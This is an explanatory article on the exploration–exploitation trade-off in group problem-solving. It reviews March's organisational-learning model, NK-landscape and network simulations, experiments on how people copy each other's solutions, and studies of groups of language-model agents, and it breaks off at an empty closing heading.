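# Exploration and exploitation in group problem-solving, in human groups and AI agent groups

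## What exploration and exploitation mean in a group

A group working on a problem can look for solutions unlike the ones it already has, or it can improve its best solution so far. Researchers call the first exploration and the second exploitation. Both take time, so a group that does more of one has less time for the other. The distinction comes from the study of organisations, and researchers now also apply it to groups of AI programs that work on a problem by sending each other messages.

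*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which exploration and exploitation conflict. Teams of three or six people had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for dealing with plastic waste. Five judges rated each idea for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. An idea therefore scores close to zero if it is startling but could never work, or if it is sensible but everybody has already heard it. The team has a reason to keep looking, because the first idea to come up is probably the one most other teams will have. It also has a reason to stop looking, because somebody has to work out how the idea would function.

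Hu and colleagues gave groups of AI agents the same task and described two of the conversations. One moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then biotechnology, then living organisms, and its final idea scored 0.55. The other kept refining a single concept, competitions to cut plastic use, and scored 0.09. They chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't prove that exploring widely works better. A group that starts with a nearly right idea might do better to stay with it.

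### March's distinction

The usual starting point is *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, put search, experimentation, play and risk-taking under exploration, and refinement, efficiency, selection and execution under exploitation. An organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments without gaining the benefits, and ends up, in March's words, with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". One that only exploits gets stuck with a stable but second-rate solution.

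March thought exploitation had an advantage over exploration. Its benefits come sooner and more reliably, and the people who did the work can see them. Practice also makes people better at what they already do, so the untried alternative looks worse by comparison. An organisation that simply learns from its results will therefore drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding that it should.

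In group problem-solving, exploration is searching for solutions that differ from those the group already has. Exploitation is adopting, refining or spreading the best solution the group already has. Spreading makes the trade-off different for a group than for a person working alone, who has no one to spread a solution to.

### What copying does to a group

Someone working alone who finds a better solution benefits without affecting anyone else. In a group, a member can benefit by copying a colleague's solution, but this may leave the group with one fewer alternative.

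March built a small simulation of this. Reality consists of 30 statements, each either true or false. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, so that on any one statement a person is right, wrong or without an opinion with equal probability. The organisation also has a set of official beliefs, which March calls the code and which starts out blank. In each period, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability $p_1$. The code is in turn updated from the beliefs of the people who are currently more accurate than it is. For each statement, $k$ is the number of these people who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it. If $k$ is positive, the code's old belief stays in place with probability $(1-p_2)^k$. For example, if $p_2$ is 0.5 and four of these people differ from the code while one agrees, $k$ is 3 and the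 old belief stays in place with probability 1/8.

Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, right or wrong, and those beliefs stop changing. How many of them are right depends on how fast people and the code learn. Each person gains by adopting the code quickly, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can learn only from people who deviate from it, and if everyone conforms quickly, their differing beliefs disappear before the code can learn from them. The best results by far came from a code that learned quickly from people who conformed slowly.

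People in this model never discover anything, so as long as membership is fixed, the group can only know what its fifty members knew at the start. The chance that none of them starts with the right belief about a given fact is $(2/3)^{50}$, or about one in 640 million. The group therefore practically always starts with a correct belief about every fact, spread across different members, along with about as many wrong beliefs. Any correct belief missing at the end was lost as the members' beliefs converged. Exploration in a group therefore partly means keeping alternatives that some member already has.

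March also found that a group mixing fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Before beliefs settled, the slow learners contributed most of the gain and the fast learners received most of it, so no one had a personal reason to learn slowly. Newcomers could help in a similar way where everyone else conformed quickly. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but less of what they knew was already in the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later paper that builds on March's, emphasises the more optimistic finding that a well-organised group can learn where its members could not learn alone.

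In March's model, people copy a rulebook, but in the simulation in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), they copy one another. Exploration is then each individual's own search, and exploitation is imitation. A population that only imitated could only spread solutions that someone already had, while one that only searched never shared what it found. Both did poorly on rugged problems, which have several good-looking solutions that small changes can't improve.

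### Three kinds of task

How much a group should explore depends on what it has to produce. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on human, AI and mixed groups, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) attribute much of the debate over good and bad group structures to differences between tasks. Independence preserves alternatives, which helps with some tasks, while conformity spreads the current best one, which helps with others.

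Researchers sort group tasks in several ways. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), a simulation study, uses the categories generate, choose, coordinate and negotiate. Three kinds of task matter most for the evidence on exploration and exploitation: producing one creative idea, finding a correct answer, and coordinating action.

The plastic-waste task is a creative task. It has no answer key, and an idea is valuable partly because it differs from other ideas, so the task itself requires some exploration.

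A mathematics problem has a correct answer. Only one member of the group needs to find it, but the others then have to accept it. Psychologists call this a disjunctive task, and they ask whether the problem has a "eureka effect", meaning that everyone recognises the right answer on hearing it (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012, *Group Performance and Leadership*). Extra proposals do little harm beyond taking up time when a problem has this effect, but otherwise each wrong proposal is another answer the group might choose.

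Coordinating action means making the members' actions fit together, as when several programmers write parts of one program. A mediocre plan that everybody follows can beat a better plan that only half the team has switched to. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern for AI agents. Working in a group tends to help them on work that splits into separate parts, but can hurt on work whose steps depend closely on each other, because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

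Real projects mix these kinds of task. In the same week, a software team may need an original design, a correct algorithm and code that fits together. Still, Hemmatian and colleagues warn that a finding well established for one kind of task may be untested for another.

### Breadth and smoothness

When a group solves a problem by talking, the transcript is often the best available record of how it searched. A transcript's breadth is easy to confuse with its smoothness. Breadth is the range of ideas the whole conversation covers, regardless of the order of turns, while smoothness is how close each turn is in meaning to the previous one.

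Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing plastic waste. Ana suggests a deposit on bottles. Ben says people bring back what's worth something, so he proposes a bottle they can use as compost. Chloe answers that if packaging can rot, farmers could grow it, perhaps from seaweed. Ana adds that a seaweed farm would catch the plastic already drifting in the bay. The conversation is broad because it moves from bottle deposits to seaweed farms in four turns, but it is also smooth because each reply builds on the one before.

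The group could also raise the same four ideas in a different order. Ben opens with bottles that turn into compost, Ana wants a seaweed farm to catch drifting plastic, Chloe proposes a deposit, and Ben thinks of seaweed packaging. The breadth is the same, but the sequence is no longer smooth.

A discussion can be smooth without being broad. Suppose Ana proposes a deposit of ten cents. Ben thinks twenty would bring more bottles back, Chloe points out that shops would then want a machine to pay it out, and Ana asks whether the machine could pay in vouchers. A discussion can also be neither smooth nor broad, when everyone stays on the deposit scheme but nobody responds to anyone else. For example, Ana wants the deposit at twenty cents, Ben asks who will clean the machines, Chloe says children could collect bottles after football matches, and Ana wonders about a logo.

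That last case is a matter of degree, because a narrow conversation cannot be as disjointed as a wide one. If all its remarks are close in meaning, consecutive remarks must be too. Length also matters, because a conversation can cover a wide range of meanings in small steps over thirty turns but hardly over four. The same limits apply when researchers measure breadth and smoothness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each remark.

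A group can also explore smoothly, as the three did in their first conversation, so smoothness is not a sign of exploitation. And a group can cover many topics without exploring the problem, for example by drifting off to talk about football.

### Agent groups

An agent group is a group of large language model instances that exchange messages. A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text it receives, and an instance is one running copy with its own instructions. Typically, a controlling program sends an agent the task and a transcript of what the others have written so far, adds the agent's reply, and passes the updated transcript to the next agent.

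The designers also choose a discussion protocol, which sets who speaks, what they can do in a turn and when the discussion ends. In one protocol that Hu and colleagues used, each agent, on its turn, had to agree with the current idea, modify it substantially or replace it. The discussion ended when all the agents agreed or the turns ran out. These options make the choice between exploration and exploitation almost explicit. Replacing the idea is exploration and agreeing with it is exploitation, while a substantial modification could be either.

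Agent groups differ from human groups in at least two ways. First, the members may be copies of one model. Most research on agent groups uses such copies, according to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). When people estimate a quantity, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels part of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, had groups of up to 30 copies make order-of-magnitude estimates. About 87 per cent of the squared error was common to all copies of a model, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6 per cent. The models were small, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones, but averaging cannot remove an error that every copy makes. In March's terms, a group of copies may start with little of the variety that slow learners would preserve.

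The other difference is that each agent can reread the whole transcript, whereas a person in a 12-minute meeting works mostly from memory. In the experiments of Pappu and colleagues, every agent had the full transcript whenever it spoke. Having the transcript ought to help exploration, because an agent can easily return to an abandoned idea. It might also hurt exploration, because copies of one model that read the same text are likely to write similar things.

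### Process loss

Groups often achieve less than their members could have achieved. Psychologists call the shortfall process loss. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the standard formula, which comes from Hackman and Morris:

Actual group performance = group potential − process losses + process gains

Potential is what the same people would produce without working as a group, and researchers estimate it differently for different tasks. For brainstorming, they have people write down ideas alone, then pool the lists and remove duplicates. Groups that talk hardly ever produce as many ideas as these "nominal groups", so they explore less, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Larger groups do not necessarily make up for this loss. When Hu and colleagues compared teams of six with teams of three, the larger teams had slightly less creative ideas, among both people and agents, though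 both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

If a task has a correct answer, a group's potential is that of its best member. Suppose each of $N$ people independently has a chance $p$ of solving the problem. At least one of them solves it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which for $p = 0.5$ is 75 per cent with two people and 87.5 per cent with three. The group must still pick the right answer, and the status of the person who has it can affect whether the group does. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the correct solution when the pilot had it before the discussion, compared with one in three when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had it. In these cases the crew had explored enough to find the solution but failed to exploit it.

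Groups of AI agents also fail to choose correct answers that their members have found. On a set of school mathematics problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single agent was right 34.3 per cent of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4 per cent of the time. Voting closed almost none of that gap, because adding voters only makes the group more likely to choose the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. The agents had to answer before giving any reasoning, which presumably lowered all these scores.

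Discussion does not always produce better results than a vote. Pappu and colleagues had four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and gave one agent the official reasoning. Even when the others knew who the expert was and were told to start from its ranking, the group's error was 30.6, compared with 20.0 for the expert alone. When all four agents had the expert information, the group's error was 19.1, so discussion did not itself cause the larger error. In two similar tasks, groups that proposed more compromises between the expert and the other agents did worse relative to the expert.

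The size of a process loss depends heavily on how the group's potential is defined. The largest loss that Pappu and colleagues report for question-answering is 41 per cent, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They counted a question towards the potential if any of the four agents could answer it, which gave a potential of 47.5 per cent, and the group scored 28 per cent. The best single agent scored 29 per cent, so the group lost one percentage point relative to its strongest member, on a test of 100 questions.

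## Computer simulations of groups searching for solutions

It is hard to tell whether a real group stopped searching too early, because nobody knows what it would have found if it had continued. In a simulation, the researcher knows the score of every possible solution and can run the same search a thousand times, changing only who sees whose work. Simulated agents are much simpler than people or language models. Each is a short program that holds one solution at a time and follows fixed rules for changing it.

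### The NK model

Many of these simulations use the NK model, an artificial problem that Stuart Kauffman proposed in the late 1980s for studying evolution. A solution consists of $N$ yes-or-no choices, written as a row of 1s and 0s, so there are $2^N$ possible solutions. A solution's score is the average of its choices' contributions. Each contribution depends on the choice itself and on $K$ of the others. For every combination of these $K + 1$ choices, the computer picks the contribution at random between 0 and 1.

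Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, give an example with $N=4$ and $K=2$. Each digit's contribution depends on its own value and on the next two digits, going back to the start of the row when it runs out. In the solution 0110, the first digit heads the combination 011 and contributes 0.3. The second heads 110 and contributes 0.2, the third heads 100 and contributes 0.5, and the fourth heads 001 and contributes 0.1. The score is

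$$\frac{0.3+0.2+0.5+0.1}{4}=0.275$$

Suppose someone changes the third digit. Three of the four combinations contain it, so three contributions take new random values and only the fourth digit's contribution stays the same. A change that improves the third digit's contribution can therefore lower those of the first two. If $K$ were 0, each change would affect only one contribution, and anyone could find the best solution by optimising the digits one at a time. In general, the correlation between the scores of two solutions that differ in a single digit is $1-(K+1)/N$. With four digits, it is 0.75 at $K=0$, 0.25 at $K=2$ and zero at $K=3$, where knowing one solution's score doesn't help predict the scores of its neighbours.

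This is why a higher $K$ makes a problem rugged. A solution is a peak if no single change improves it. At $K=0$ there is one peak, and it is the best solution. When every digit depends on every other, there are on average $2^N/(N+1)$ peaks, or about 315 for twelve digits. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) used a landscape with $N=16$ and $K=5$ that had 296 peaks. The 295 inferior peaks scored 81 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 60 per cent for all solutions. So a searcher stuck on a peak usually has a fairly good solution, but can't tell from small changes whether a better one exists.

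Practical problems can have the same structure. Suppose the shops in a town collect bottles by hand for a small deposit. If the town only raises the deposit, people return more bottles than the shops can handle. If it only buys return machines, too few bottles come back to justify the cost. Doing both at once would work better than the present scheme, but someone who tries one change at a time will conclude that the present scheme is the best available.

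### Why copying a better solution can hurt

A three-digit problem is enough to show the effect on a group. Suppose 000 scores 5, any solution with one 1 scores 2, any solution with two 1s scores 3, and 111 scores 9. The value of each digit depends on both of the others, so $K$ is 2. The two peaks are 000 and 111.

Ann holds 000, which scores 5, and Ben holds 110, which scores 3. If Ben copies Ann immediately, both hold 000. Changing any one digit of 000 lowers the score to 2, so both stay at 5. If Ben instead searches alone for one round, he compares the three solutions he can reach by changing one digit of 110. Two score 2, but 111 scores 9. He moves to 111, Ann copies him, and both score 9.

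Ben's solution was worse than Ann's but closer to the best one, and neither of them could tell that from the scores. Copying Ann at once would have been sensible for Ben, since it would have raised his score from 3 to 5. Delaying also doesn't always help. If Ben had started with 100, his best single change would have been to 000, which is Ann's solution, so he would have reached it after a round of working alone anyway.

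In most simulations an agent tries only one randomly chosen change per round. Starting from 110, Ben would have a one-in-three chance of trying the right digit, and after a wrong try he would keep what he had. If he searches alone for $t$ rounds, he reaches 111 with probability $1-(2/3)^t$, which is 33 per cent after one round, 70 per cent after three and 87 per cent after five. Each further round of searching alone raises this probability by less, and meanwhile he goes without the 5 points he could have had by copying.

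### Slow networks in the long run

In a larger group, the delay can come from the network, the pattern of who can see whose solution. Researchers usually measure a network's efficiency by its average path length, the mean number of steps between two members. The average is one step if everyone sees everyone else, and about 34 if 100 members stand in a line and each sees only their immediate neighbors. In an efficient network, where paths are short, a good solution reaches everybody quickly.

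David Lazer and Allan Friedman compared such networks in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), and most later simulations derive from theirs. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014) describes and reuses their design, in which 100 agents work on a moderately rugged NK problem. An agent copies a contact's solution if that solution scores higher than its own. It can also explore by changing one random digit of its solution. The group's performance is the average score of all 100 agents.

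Efficient networks did better at first, but inefficient ones did better in the long run. In an efficient network, the best early solution spreads to everyone within a few rounds, which raises the average sharply. But then all 100 agents search around the same solution. It has twenty digits, so there are only twenty single changes to try, and most of the agents repeat one another's work. Once the group reaches a peak, none of those changes helps. When the agents are arranged in a line, a solution takes many rounds to travel from one end to the other. Meanwhile, distant agents climb different peaks, some of which are higher.

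Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, found the same pattern over time in a similar model. Their fully connected group improved abruptly and then stopped, while a group connected in a ring, where each agent saw two neighbours, improved steadily and overtook it.

The advice for a real group therefore depends on how long it has, but nobody knows how many simulated rounds correspond to a 12-minute meeting. The size of the gap between networks also depends on how Lazer and Friedman scored solutions. They expressed each score as a share of the maximum and raised it to the eighth power, so a solution 90 per cent as good as the best counts for only 43 per cent as much. This scoring suits problems where only an outstanding solution is worth much. The long-run advantage of a slow network would be smaller for problems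 where a decent solution is nearly as useful as the best.

### Copying the best or copying the majority

Lazer and Friedman's agents copied whichever contact was doing best. Barkoczi and Galesic tested whether their result depended on that rule. They gave 100 agents random starting solutions with $N=15$, on either a smooth problem ($K=0$) or a rugged one ($K=7$), and ran each search for 200 steps. At every step, each agent did the following:

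1. It picked three of its contacts at random, or nine in other runs, and looked at their solutions.
2. It singled out one of these solutions. Under the best-member rule this was the one with the highest score, and under the conformity rule it was the most common one. If all were equally common, a conformist went straight to step 4.
3. It compared that solution with its own and switched if the other scored higher.
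4. If it had not switched, it changed one random digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score rose.

All agents in a group used the same rule and the same sample size. Barkoczi and Galesic repeated each combination 1,000 times and averaged the results.

On the smooth problem, every group eventually found the best solution, and the best-member groups found it first. On the rugged problem, the best-member groups led early but then settled on a single inferior solution. Conformists who looked at three contacts overtook them and had the highest final scores by a wide margin. These conformists also beat agents who searched alone, so their advantage did not come only from exploring more. Good solutions still spread among them, but later than in the best-member groups.

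Copying the majority preserves variety because at the start there is no majority. With 32,768 possible solutions and 100 agents, an agent's three contacts will almost always hold three different solutions, and the conformist then searches alone. A simple calculation shows how much this slows the spread of a new solution. Suppose that a certain share of an agent's contacts hold the best solution found so far, and the rest all hold different ones. The chance that the agent's rule picks out the best solution is then roughly as follows.

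| Rule | Contacts sampled | 10% hold the solution | 50% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| Best member | 9 | 61% | over 99% |
| Conformity | 3 | 3% | 50% |
| Conformity | 9 | 23% | 98% |

When agents sample three contacts, those using the best-member rule are about ten times as likely as conformists to adopt a rare solution. Once half the contacts hold the solution, they are less than twice as likely to adopt it. Conformity with a small sample therefore delays copying when a solution is new but allows it once several agents have adopted the solution. A larger sample also makes it easier for an early solution to take over, which may explain why groups that sampled three contacts outperformed those that sampled nine under both rules.

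In this model, step 3 stops conformists from adopting any solution worse than their own, so a popular but poor solution cannot spread to someone with a better one. People who conform to a majority in a meeting have no such rule, so they can give up a better solution for a worse one.

Barkoczi and Galesic then ran both rules, with samples of three, on ten networks. Under the best-member rule, the inefficient networks scored higher, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Under conformity, the efficient networks scored higher, as Mason and Watts had found with human participants. The correlation between a network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two members, and its final score was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under conformity. The change of sign is clear, but the exact figures mean little because there were only ten networks and several had the same diameter.

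Their explanation is that the network and the copying rule need to balance each other. Best-member agents exploit so readily that they need a slow network to keep their solutions different. Conformists already spread solutions slowly, so a slow network holds them back further, while an efficient one helps solutions spread. Another possible reason is that an efficient network prolongs conformists' exploration. Conformists search alone when their sampled contacts disagree, and contacts probably disagree less in a network of tight clusters, where they copy one another and grow alike. The averages alone can't show how much each mechanism contributes.

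Real groups presumably mix copying by score with copying by popularity. In *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic (2026) let simulated networks compete and the more successful ones reproduce, to see which mixtures would emerge. The two rules could coexist, but their proportions varied with the network and the complexity of the task, and no one mixture was best in every case.

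### How rugged the problem is, and how large the group

Lazer and Friedman used moderately rugged problems, and the effect of the network turns out to depend on ruggedness. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same kind of model with twenty digits and every value of $K$ from 0 to 19. For each value they generated 100 problems, ran each 100 times, and counted how often at least one agent found the best solution. In the long run, the line found it more often than the fully connected network at intermediate values of $K$, and the difference shrank towards zero as $K$ approached 0 or 19. They found the same pattern when the agents had to plan the shortest route through a set of cities, with difficulty increasing with the number of cities.

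On easy problems, groups find the best solution whatever their network. On the hardest, an agent can't tell from a contact's good score where better solutions lie, so it makes little difference whose solutions the agent can see. But Herrmann and colleagues measured success by whether groups found the single best solution, which may exaggerate how little the network matters on the hardest problems. If almost no group finds that solution, all networks do equally badly by this measure, even if one produces better solutions on average. Campbell and colleagues used average scores and found that a ring of agents who copied whole solutions outperformed a fully connected group on harder problems too.

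Group size also matters. Fontanari and Rodrigues varied it from a handful of agents to several thousand, on problems with twelve digits and either one peak or 53. Half the time, on average, an agent changed a random digit, whether or not this helped. Otherwise it copied one digit from its best-performing contact. The search ended when any agent found the best solution. Fontanari and Rodrigues measured the total work as the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds. Agents with no contact serve as the baseline. One such agent needs about 4,545 rounds on average, and ten need about a tenth as many, so the total work stays roughly the same as the group grows.

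On the smooth problem, full connection was best at every size, though beyond about twelve agents the extra members increasingly duplicated work. The rugged problem gave a more complicated picture:

- In groups of fewer than about ten, full connection was still best.
- Between roughly 20 and 2,000 agents, groups in which each agent had more than 15 contacts did much worse than agents with no contact. Cutting links helped a great deal.
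- When the agents outnumbered the 4,096 possible solutions, full connection was best again, because somebody was likely to start close to the top.

A small, fully connected group needed the least computation. Removing links from a large group helped somewhat, but less than having fewer members. This seems to limit the case for slow networks considerably, since most teams that hold a discussion are in the size range where Fontanari and Rodrigues found no benefit in restricting contact. However, the threshold of ten agents is specific to their model and fell as agents copied more often, down to two when copying was almost constant, so it should not be taken as a rule for committees.

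A central agent that sees everyone's work, and whose work everyone sees, had a similar effect. On the rugged problem, this arrangement worked well with up to about 30 agents. In larger groups, the central agent would reach an inferior peak and draw the others to it. Reia and Fontanari found a partial remedy in a network of 125 agents arranged in tight clusters around a very well-connected central agent. On a rugged problem, this network beat two others that had the same number of links but much less clustering. It did best when the central agent copied slightly more readily than the others, and badly when that agent ignored everyone or copied all the time.

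### From copying to conversation

In Lazer and Friedman's model and in Barkoczi and Galesic's, an agent either copies another's entire solution or none of it. People who talk to each other also combine parts of two proposals, suggest changes to someone else's, and point out flaws in an idea. Later models add simple versions of each of these, which weakens the case for slow networks.

Campbell and colleagues let agents combine solutions. An agent that met a better-scoring neighbour copied each of the neighbour's digits with a probability of one half and otherwise kept its own. These partial copiers did better than full copiers on every problem with more than one peak, and their advantage grew as the problems became more rugged. The network mattered less. Among partial copiers, the ring's advantage largely disappeared at moderate ruggedness, and the fully connected group did better on the most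 rugged problems. In a fully connected group, a partial copier can mix its solution with any of 99 others, which at first produces more variety than mixing repeatedly with the same two neighbours.

Combining solutions doesn't always help, as the three-digit example shows. If Ben mixes his 110 with Ann's 000, half the time he ends up with a single 1, which scores worse than either original. He can never reach 111 this way, because neither of them has a 1 in third place, so someone has to find that digit through their own search. Campbell and colleagues also found that part of the benefit had nothing to do with combining good ideas. When agents in the fully connected group copied between 5 and 13 of the 15 digits, they did better if they filled the remaining places with random digits than if they kept their own. The extra variety helped, but only up to a point. Average scores were highest at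 a moderate level of diversity, and this level was higher on more rugged problems.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates agents that can also give each other suggestions. Sixteen agents search a map of 10,000 cells for the highest point. Each has one of 100 skills, which lets it see the heights of certain cells a few steps away. An agent that copies moves to the position of whichever contact is highest. An agent that collaborates stays in its own region but also sees what its contacts' skills would reveal there, as if it had asked them what they would do in its place.

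The line beat the fully connected network when the agents only copied, but lost to it when they only collaborated. Copying raised the average quality of the solutions but made the best one worse than what the same sixteen agents found with no contact. A group that needs one good design can accept a lower average, but the average matters when people each have to act on their own solution. Akçakır and colleagues also had groups collaborate first and copy afterwards. With at least one round of collaboration before copying, the fully connected network did better than the line on both measures, because a single round of copying was enough to give everyone the best solution. A well-connected group could therefore avoid the apparent conflict between exploration and exploitation by exploring first and exploiting afterwards.

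However, the suggestions in this model carry no penalty and are always correct, since an agent learns the true height of every cell its contacts can see. When Akçakır and colleagues limited how many contacts an agent could consult at once, frequent collaboration and dense networks helped less, though dense networks still did best when agents mostly collaborated.

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest equivalent to criticism. Its agents share test results, so one agent's failed test can rule out possibilities for others. Suppose every wrong possibility is replaced by two new ones each round, and each contact's results eliminate a tenth of an agent's wrong possibilities. With $d$ contacts, the number of wrong possibilities is multiplied by about $2 \times 0.9^d$ each round. With six contacts the factor is 1.06 and the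 number grows, while with seven it is 0.96 and the wrong possibilities die out.

Whether such a threshold exists depends on the problem. A wrong guess at a password rules out nothing else, so sharing it only saves others from repeating it. When a fault could lie in any branch of a system, clearing one branch helps only those searching that branch, and fewer agents share a branch as the search goes deeper. Communication helps most where the same component appears in many candidate solutions, because showing it is wrong eliminates all of them. On three problems of this last kind, rule-based agents behaved much as Zheng and colleagues predicted. Language models only partly matched the theory, and some did not share their results.

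All the NK simulations above start their agents in different, random places. This assumption matters because a slow network can preserve only the variety that already exists. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) put sixteen copies of a language model on networks of different efficiency and had them search a map. By default, the agents tended to start at the centre, and the network had no significant effect on their scores. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, efficient networks did better. Adding that sentence raised scores by more than three times the estimated difference between networks, so designers who study only the network may be overlooking the larger effect of how agents are told to start.

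These models have no counterpart to smoothness. The number of different solutions in a simulated group roughly corresponds to breadth, but agents don't take turns replying to one another, so the simulations cannot show whether it helps for each remark to follow from the last. They also leave out much of the difficulty of choosing. In the models of Lazer and Friedman and of Barkoczi and Galesic, an agent that considers a better solution can tell at once that it is better, and adopts it. A simulated group can fail because it never finds the best solution or because the solution never reaches everyone, but not because its members consider the right answer and reject it. The air crews that rejected a gunner's correct answer had no score to show them it was correct.

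## Experiments in which people see each other's solutions

A simulated agent copies by whatever rule its programmer chose. To find out what people copy, researchers give volunteers at computers the same problem and show each of them the answers of certain others. The volunteers usually can't talk to each other. As in a simulation, the researchers decide who sees whose answers, but each volunteer decides whether to copy an answer, adjust it or try something new.

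### Guessing a number

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) gave groups of up to about twenty people one of the simplest problems that can still mislead people. In each of 15 rounds, participants guessed a number between 0 and 100 and received a score, without knowing the formula behind it. They also saw their network neighbours' guesses and scores before guessing again. In some groups everyone saw everyone. In others, people saw only those close to them on a ring, a random selection of the group, or mostly close neighbours plus a few distant members. Researchers call the last arrangement a small-world network, because a few long links are enough to bring everyone within a few steps of everyone else.

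The best network depended on the formula. When the scores rose to a single peak, the fully connected groups did best, since a person who saw a better guess only had to move towards it. When there were three peaks, one higher than the others, the small-world network did best. Groups whose members saw only their close neighbours did best on the hardest formula, which had a broad hill of fairly good scores and a narrow, higher peak elsewhere.

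The narrow peak is hard for a well-connected group to find because members who see the broad hill can move to it and stop searching. In a fully connected group, the first person to find the hill shows it to everyone at once. As an invented example, suppose the peak covers five of the 101 possible numbers, so a random guess has about a 5 per cent chance of landing on it. If ten people are guessing at random, the chance that at least one of them hits it within three rounds is 78 per cent. If nine have already moved to the hill and only one is still guessing, the chance is 14 per cent.

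Mason and colleagues also found that group members tended to converge on similar guesses even when another, equally good solution existed. This could happen without conformity, because a participant with a poor score has good reason to move towards the guess of a neighbour who is doing well, and no reason to look for another solution that is only as good. Whatever the cause, the group would miss the better solution if the other one had been better.

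### Searching a map

The guessing game results fit the simulations well, with dense networks doing better on easy problems and sparse ones on hard problems. Mason and Watts (2012) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Collaborative learning in networks* and got a different result. They ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a map for the best place to drill for oil, and each could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. The map had many minor peaks, which should have favoured the inefficient networks.

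Players who saw each other's results did better on average than players who searched alone, because good locations spread. Efficient networks did better than inefficient ones. Hemmatian and colleagues mistakenly list the experiment among the evidence that inefficient networks do better on complex problems.

Mason and Watts attribute the result to the decisions of individual players. In the simulations, each agent's willingness to explore was fixed in advance, and the network determined only what the agent saw. The players' willingness to explore varied with the network they were in, with how much more the highest peak was worth than the lower ones, and with strategic considerations, presumably including the hope that somebody else would do the searching. A person at a location worth half the maximum may well keep looking, whereas the simulated agents did not consider how much they could gain.

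Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) suggest in *Facts and Figuring* that people in an efficient network explore more because it is less clustered, rather than because it is efficient. Clustering is the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, the fully connected network was both the most efficient and the most clustered. But when everyone has exactly three contacts, links between a person's contacts don't reach the rest of the group, so efficient networks tend to be less clustered. On this reading, the simulation and the experiment agree that clustering goes with less exploration.

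The proposed mechanism is that people hesitate to adopt something new until several others have. Within a cluster, a person sees the same answer from two or three neighbors, so it looks like a consensus. *Learning along with others*, a paper from the laboratory that ran the guessing game, provides some independent support for this. In its experiments, which used more complex problems, people tended to imitate solutions that were already common or becoming more common. They also imitated solutions that scored well or resembled their own, and they imitated more in the early rounds.

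The guessing game fits this explanation less well. In later experiments, Mason and colleagues found that networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that call for wide exploration, even though cliques are clusters. A fully connected group is even more clustered, so the comparison with that network doesn't clearly support or contradict the explanation. But a random network has far fewer cliques, so by Shore and colleagues' account it should have explored more than the clique networks.

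Barkoczi and Galesic reconcile the findings by arguing that efficient networks do better than inefficient ones when people copy the majority, and worse when people copy the best performer. *Learning along with others* includes both rules in its list of habits, so the list doesn't show which one dominated on the oil map.

Group size is another likely reason for the clash. A good solution takes dozens of rounds to reach everybody in a line of 100 simulated agents, but two people in a ring of 16 are on average about four steps apart. Members of a lab group with a "slow" network are therefore never isolated from each other for long, and the different solutions that a slow network could preserve have little time to improve.

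### A contest between data scientists

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) agrees with the simulations. It reports 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to statistical modelling problems. Each trial compared two teams working on the same problem, one with an efficient network and one with an inefficient one, and participants were randomly assigned to a team. The team with the inefficient network won every trial, on both its average solution and its best one. If each trial consisted of two competitions, there were eight trials, and the inefficient network would have had a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight if the network made no difference.

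These two careful experiments had opposite results, and they differ most clearly in how solutions spread. In the data science competitions, people searched by making small improvements and adopted only solutions better than their own, much as Lazer and Friedman's agents do. Players on the oil map could copy for other reasons or not copy at all. The competitions therefore show that networks that spread solutions slowly can help real people who copy strictly by score, but they are weaker evidence about groups in which people also copy solutions that are popular or resemble their own.

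Frequent copying does not always hurt a group, even though the simulations might suggest it does. *Learning along with others* found that people who imitated tended to do well, and so did people whose fellow group members imitated frequently, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that people seldom stop at an exact copy. When someone copies a good solution and changes one part of it, the others have something new to copy. The preference for imitating similar solutions may help, because it is easier to improve an idea one already partly understands.

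### Facts and theories

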